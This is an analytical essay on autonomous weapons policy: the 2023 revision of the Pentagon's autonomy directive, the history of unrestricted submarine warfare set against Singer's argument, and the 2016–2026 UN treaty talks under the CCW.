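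The directive does not forbid autonomous weapons that target people. Such a weapon must go through the review, but the deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The 2012 version did not allow the legal review to be waived. The 2023 waiver clause lacks that exception, although a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews. The directive excludes mines, cyber weapons and unarmed vehicles, so it did not cover the drone on Cape Cod.

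### What changed in 2023

A Pentagon official called the revision "a clarification, not a major change", according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon System Directive* (2023). Scharre (2023), who had led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, went through the new text line by line in *NOTEWORTHY* and largely agreed about the review process. Several of the smaller changes are important, though.

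The new glossary defines "specific target group", the phrase that distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons. A particular formation of tanks or flotilla of ships qualifies, but a general class or model does not. By the Pentagon's test, a weapon ordered to find any carrier, and failing that any battleship, is autonomous even if a human wrote the list, as Work's commander did. The Russian drone that looked for propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia was also autonomous by this test.

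Kendall had asked about a missile that searches a few hundred square meters for an armored vehicle. The same missile is semi-autonomous if the operator has selected a particular column of vehicles there, and autonomous if the operator only expects to find some armor in the area.

Other changes tightened the rule. The limits on an attack now include a geographic area as well as a period of time. A substantially modified weapon needs a new review. Technologies and data must be "explainable by relevant personnel", which is the closest the directive comes to Selva's question about the vehicle's mind. This requirement will be difficult to meet because, as Scharre notes, deep learning systems often have problems with transparency.

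The revision also loosened some requirements. Testing and training must now "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons work as expected, where before they had to "ensure" it. Supervised weapons can now defend a base from a distance without senior review, even if nobody is close enough to shut them down by hand.

The directive no longer includes a 2012 rule that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles must be unable to choose new targets themselves if they lose contact with their operators. The practical effect may be small, since a weapon designed to choose new targets in that situation would now count as having an autonomous mode and would need review. But the directive no longer explicitly addresses lost contact, which is when armed forces have most reason to want autonomy, as jamming in Ukraine has shown.

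### Appropriate judgment or meaningful control

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 directive, including the phrase about human judgment. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic noted in *New US policy on autonomous weapons flawed* that the directive binds only the Defense Department. It does not cover the CIA, which has been active in armed drone operations abroad, and the government has no policy for police or border agencies.

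The criticism of the wording is fair, because "appropriate" sets no minimum level of human judgment. If the reviewers decide that it is enough for a person to choose the valley and the hour in which a weapon hunts people, the weapon meets the standard. The directive does not require them to tell the public about that decision. Supporters of "meaningful human control" want a minimum that officials cannot lower.

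There is a reasonable case for flexibility, however. A ship's crew cannot approve every shot at a volley of missiles, and a drone that attacks radars at sea needs less supervision than one that attacks vehicles in a town. No single level of control would suit all of these cases. "Meaningful" is also not much more precise than "appropriate". When Kendall tried to apply it to his missile, he could not say whether the missile met the standard. The Pentagon also had a diplomatic reason to keep its own phrase, which Scharre describes as a centerpiece of the American position at the United Nations.

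A flexible standard could still set a fixed minimum for weapons that select people as targets. The directive already treats people differently from equipment, since none of its standing exemptions from senior review covers autonomous weapons that target people. The Pentagon could go further and require a person to approve each attack on people, without affecting Aegis.

Such a requirement would be more secure as a statute, because the directive is the Pentagon's own policy and a deputy secretary can reissue it or waive its review. In 2026 a Senate committee proposed rules on autonomous weapons for the 2027 defense bill. Any statute would depend on its definitions as much as the directive does. It would include Aegis if it covered every weapon that fires without approval, but exempting any weapon whose operator had chosen a type of target would leave out the drone that searched for propane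 tanks.

An Autonomous Warfare Command was announced in September 2026. Under the directive, each weapon is reviewed separately, and again if its algorithms change substantially. That procedure suits a missile that takes ten years to develop better than it suits large numbers of drones whose software may change every few weeks.

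## Would a limit hold? The submarine comparison, the article's reception and the treaty talks

Any directive, statute or treaty that limits autonomous weapons is a promise made in peacetime. Rosenberg and Markoff end their article by asking whether such a promise would survive a war against an enemy of similar strength that was using fully autonomous weapons. Their answer comes from Peter Singer, a specialist on the future of war at the think tank New America, who compares autonomous weapons to submarines.

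### Singer's argument

In the First World War, German submarines sank civilian ships without making sure that the people aboard were safe. Americans regarded this "unrestricted" submarine warfare as barbaric, and it helped bring the United States into the war. Afterwards the United States helped negotiate a treaty against it. But by the article's count, the US military ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within six hours of Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941. Singer concludes that a country's promises about a new weapon are weak evidence of what it will do once the weapon is familiar and the country is losing.

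Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty of 1930 held submarines to the same law as surface warships. No warship could sink a merchant ship before putting its passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats did not count as a place of safety unless the weather was good enough and land or another ship was near. A protocol of 1936 repeated these rules and opened them to all countries. By 1941 the United States, Japan and Germany had accepted them.

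A submarine that obeyed the rules was much less dangerous because it had to surface, where a small gun could sink it. It also had no room to take a freighter's crew aboard.

### An order prepared in advance

The article's figure of six hours is slightly too high. Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, issued the order at 5:52 p.m. Washington time, according to HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*. The attack had begun roughly four and a half hours earlier, at about 1:18 p.m. in Washington. Texas A&M University Press' *World War II Magazine Reviews Execute* (2009) also puts the gap at less than five hours.

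Stark could act so fast because the Navy had thought the decision through months before. Joel Holwitt, a Navy submarine officer, reconstructed the decision in a book, which Wisecup (2010) reviewed for the Naval War College in *Execute Against Japan*. In March 1941 Admiral Edward Kalbfus recommended unrestricted submarine and air warfare against Japan. The General Board, which advised the Navy's leadership, rejected the idea, but Stark kept the memorandum and had it delivered to Admiral Thomas Hart, who commanded the Asiatic Fleet from the Philippines. A staff officer briefed Hart in person, and Hart could not have mistaken what Stark wanted. Stark knew that the State Department would never agree, so he did not raise the matter there before the war. No known document shows that civilian leaders took part in the decision.

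This history weakens one part of Singer's argument. The United States was not yet at war, let alone losing one, when its admirals settled on this policy. StrategyPage's *Book Review* credits Holwitt with refuting the common view that Pearl Harbor alone caused the change.

In another way, the history makes Singer's warning more serious. For most of 1941, the top US admiral was preparing to break a treaty that still bound the country, and he had not told the diplomats responsible for it. Public assurances like Work's and Selva's may be sincere and still reveal little about contingency plans.

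The treaty did have some effect, though. American submariners had trained to fight warships, and many believed that an enemy could treat them as pirates if they torpedoed merchant ships without warning. According to Holwitt's *The Victory of Unrestricted Submarine Warfare* (2009), one captain found the new order as startling as the Japanese attack. American submarines sank only 180 ships by the end of 1942, compared with 603 in 1944 alone. Defective torpedoes were the main reason for the slow start, but Holwitt also blames timid captains and unrealistic prewar tactics, and the treaty was probably responsible for some of that timidity and poor planning.

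A limit on autonomous weapons might delay their use for less time. If a drone can already find and track a target, removing the requirement for a person's approval may take only a software update. Kendall made a similar point about the Israeli tank that needed someone to pull the trigger.

### Whether it was a war crime

By the end of the war, American submarines had sunk 1,113 merchant ships. About 27,000 of Japan's 122,000 merchant sailors died, and the blockade left many soldiers and civilians starving. Rosenberg and Markoff write that the campaign "was later acknowledged to be tantamount to a war crime", but they do not say who acknowledged it.

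Holwitt calls the campaign "technically illegal". The first submarine to leave Pearl Harbor on patrol carried written authorization, and the Navy's own rulebook, reissued in April 1944, still said that Article 22 applied. But no court tried any American for it.

The closest thing to a ruling is the Nuremberg tribunal's judgment on Karl Dönitz, who commanded Germany's submarines and later its whole navy. Starrett recounts in *Whatever Sinks Your Boat* that Admiral Chester Nimitz told the tribunal the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare from its first day in the war. In 1946 the judges found that Dönitz had broken the 1936 protocol, partly by having neutral ships sunk without warning in zones Germany had declared. They did not convict him over attacks on armed British merchant ships. They also did not base his sentence on any breach of submarine law, citing Nimitz's evidence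 and a British order to sink ships on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. Dönitz received ten years for his other offenses.

"Illegal" is therefore a fair description of the American campaign, but "acknowledged" suggests an official admission, and the article does not identify one. The judgment also suggests that if both sides in a war used forbidden autonomous weapons, the ban might remain law afterwards, but a court would find it hard to punish the losers for something the winners had done too.

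### Why some bans hold

Other bans have lasted better. In 1995, states banned blinding laser weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which they now discuss autonomous weapons. No army had made blinding lasers a normal part of war by then, and none has since. The 1925 ban on using poison gas has a worse record, since Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China. But Germany and Britain did not use it against each other's armies in the Second World War, even when they were losing.

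The 1997 landmine ban worked for a quarter of a century among the countries that joined it. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the treaty because they feared Russia. They were at peace, which suggests that a promise can fail well before the stage Singer describes.

Most of the bans that held covered weapons of limited use. Blinding lasers are banned, but an army can still shoot its enemies. Gas masks reduced the value of poison gas, and each side expected the other to retaliate. Submarines were more useful. Holwitt calculates that the US submarine force, with about 1.6 percent of the Navy's personnel, sank 55 percent of all the Japanese ships lost in the war. Japan had no comparable way to starve the United States.

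Autonomous weapons look more like submarines in this respect, because a drone that needs no radio link to a human operator can still attack when an enemy jams the signal. Cheating would also be hard to detect, because a drone that waits for approval can look identical from the outside to one that does not. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read the Russian drone's software only because nobody had encrypted it. The main argument for a ban is that most enemies could retaliate in kind, as they could with gas.

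A rule that covered only weapons that select people as targets would be more likely to hold, because armed forces would gain less by cheating. They would still gain something, since infantry are among the main targets of small drones in Ukraine.

### The Kalashnikovs of tomorrow

Singer worried about what great powers would do. The scientists who signed the 2015 open letter also worried about everyone else. Rosenberg and Markoff quote the letter's forecast that autonomous weapons will become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for violent extremists as well as armies. They leave out that the scientists predicted this if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons. They also don't mention that the scientists wanted a ban on *offensive* autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, so a purely defensive system like Aegis could have stayed.

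Eleven years later, the forecast is about half right. The parts are cheap. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone, for example, cost a few hundred dollars. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, says that individuals and criminal groups can already buy or build autonomous weapons, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). But ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the weapons were not yet in widespread use.

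The low price is also one of the better arguments against a ban. No inspector can keep object-recognition software away from a militia, so a treaty would mainly restrain the states willing to obey it. Supporters of a ban can reply that the Kalashnikov became common because governments manufactured it in enormous numbers and gave it to their allies, and that a treaty can bind governments. That is a good answer for missiles and other complex weapons, but a weaker one for small drones, which a workshop can assemble from civilian parts.

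Opponents of a ban also argue that a machine might one day make fewer mistakes than a frightened soldier. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told NPR that better technology cannot fix the ethical problem of letting an algorithm determine who lives and dies. The two sides disagree partly about whether a human must make the decision to kill, in which case no test result would be enough to justify leaving it to a machine. If the aim is instead to minimize civilian deaths, a sufficiently accurate machine would be acceptable, and the question is whether anyone can build and test one.

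### How people received the article

Little reaction to the article is documented, and it consists mostly of excerpts and reprints. On the day of publication, the conservative blog Hot Air posted the passage on Selva's ten-year estimate and his prediction that someone would try to unleash "something like a Terminator". Robohub, a robotics news site, posted the lines quoting Work's remark that the Pentagon's vision was closer to Iron Man. New America posted the submarine passage to note that the article had quoted its expert. Six days after publication, TRANSCEND Media Service, a peace-studies site, republished the whole article.

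Readers of the first two sites would have formed nearly opposite impressions, because Hot Air's extract was about a robot that decides whom to kill and Robohub's was about an official who said nobody was planning one. None of this shows whether the article influenced policy or how most readers took it.

There is no well-known critique of the article's use of the Terminator either. Mark Gubrud, a physicist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, criticized Markoff's reporting, but that was over a report from 2013. The clearest objection is in the article itself, where Work complains about the public's fear of "killer robots and Skynet", the murderous computer network in the films. Work had an interest in calming that fear, but he had a point. A reader who expects a robot with a will of its own may not see the danger in a cheap drone that flies at anything resembling a propane tank. Selva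 had been using the comparison all year, so the reporters did not invent it, and they followed it immediately with the much less frightening Cape Cod drone.

### From the 2016 conference to the 2026 conference

The article said that the Pentagon had not decided whether to seek a treaty. Diplomats in Geneva had by then held three informal meetings of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) and would decide in December 2016 whether to set up a formal group, according to Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*. They set one up, and it began work in 2017.

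Progress was slow because the CCW decides by consensus, which in practice lets any one country block an agreement. In 2019 the members approved eleven guiding principles with no legal force. In 2021 they failed to agree on starting treaty negotiations. In 2023 they asked the experts to draft "elements" of an instrument by 2026, without deciding whether it would be binding.

The experts agreed on those elements in September 2026, after the United States and Russia had weakened them. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) summarizes a Washington Post account based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. In about 15 hours behind closed doors, the two delegations removed requirements that weapons be "predictable" and "reliable" and that a human verify AI-identified targets before an attack.

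The Pentagon's own directive requires tests that give sufficient confidence that a weapon will work as expected, so the United States probably made its deletions mainly to avoid turning such rules into a commitment to other countries. It can waive or rewrite a directive when it wants to.

Supporters of a treaty tried to use the November conference to start real negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of talks in 2027, with a draft treaty by the end of that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The Peruvian diplomat who was to chair the relevant committee suggested 2028 instead.

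On October 29 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call for negotiations. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. The margin overstates support for a binding treaty, because the resolution called for "an instrument", which could be a set of voluntary guidelines. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

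At the conference, from November 16 to 21, Russia resisted most. It objected to the agenda on the first day, and *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. The United States proposed five years of discussion about voluntary guidelines. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol.

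Delegates spent the last night arguing over single words, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, published in the newsletter of Lex International, an advocacy group that was unhappy with the result. Supporters of a treaty had already given up the word "protocol", which would have made the outcome binding. At about two in the morning they offered to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly rejected both the verb and the prohibitions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions.

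The final decision gives government experts until 2028 to draw up an instrument, still by consensus. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said they should work out which weapons humanitarian law already forbids and which states could regulate, according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. Løvold writes that the United States and Russia got what they had sought, which slightly exaggerates the American result. Washington had asked for five years and a commitment to voluntary guidelines, and it got two years and no commitment either way. Both countries can still veto whatever the experts produce.

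The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a "significant achievement", while campaigners called it watered down. The decision keeps the major military powers in the talks, which matters if a limit has to bind the countries most able to break it. But after nine years of formal meetings, the CCW has produced no binding rule on autonomous weapons.

States that want a treaty sooner could write one outside the CCW, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia could not block such a treaty, but it would not bind Russia, the United States or Israel unless they joined.
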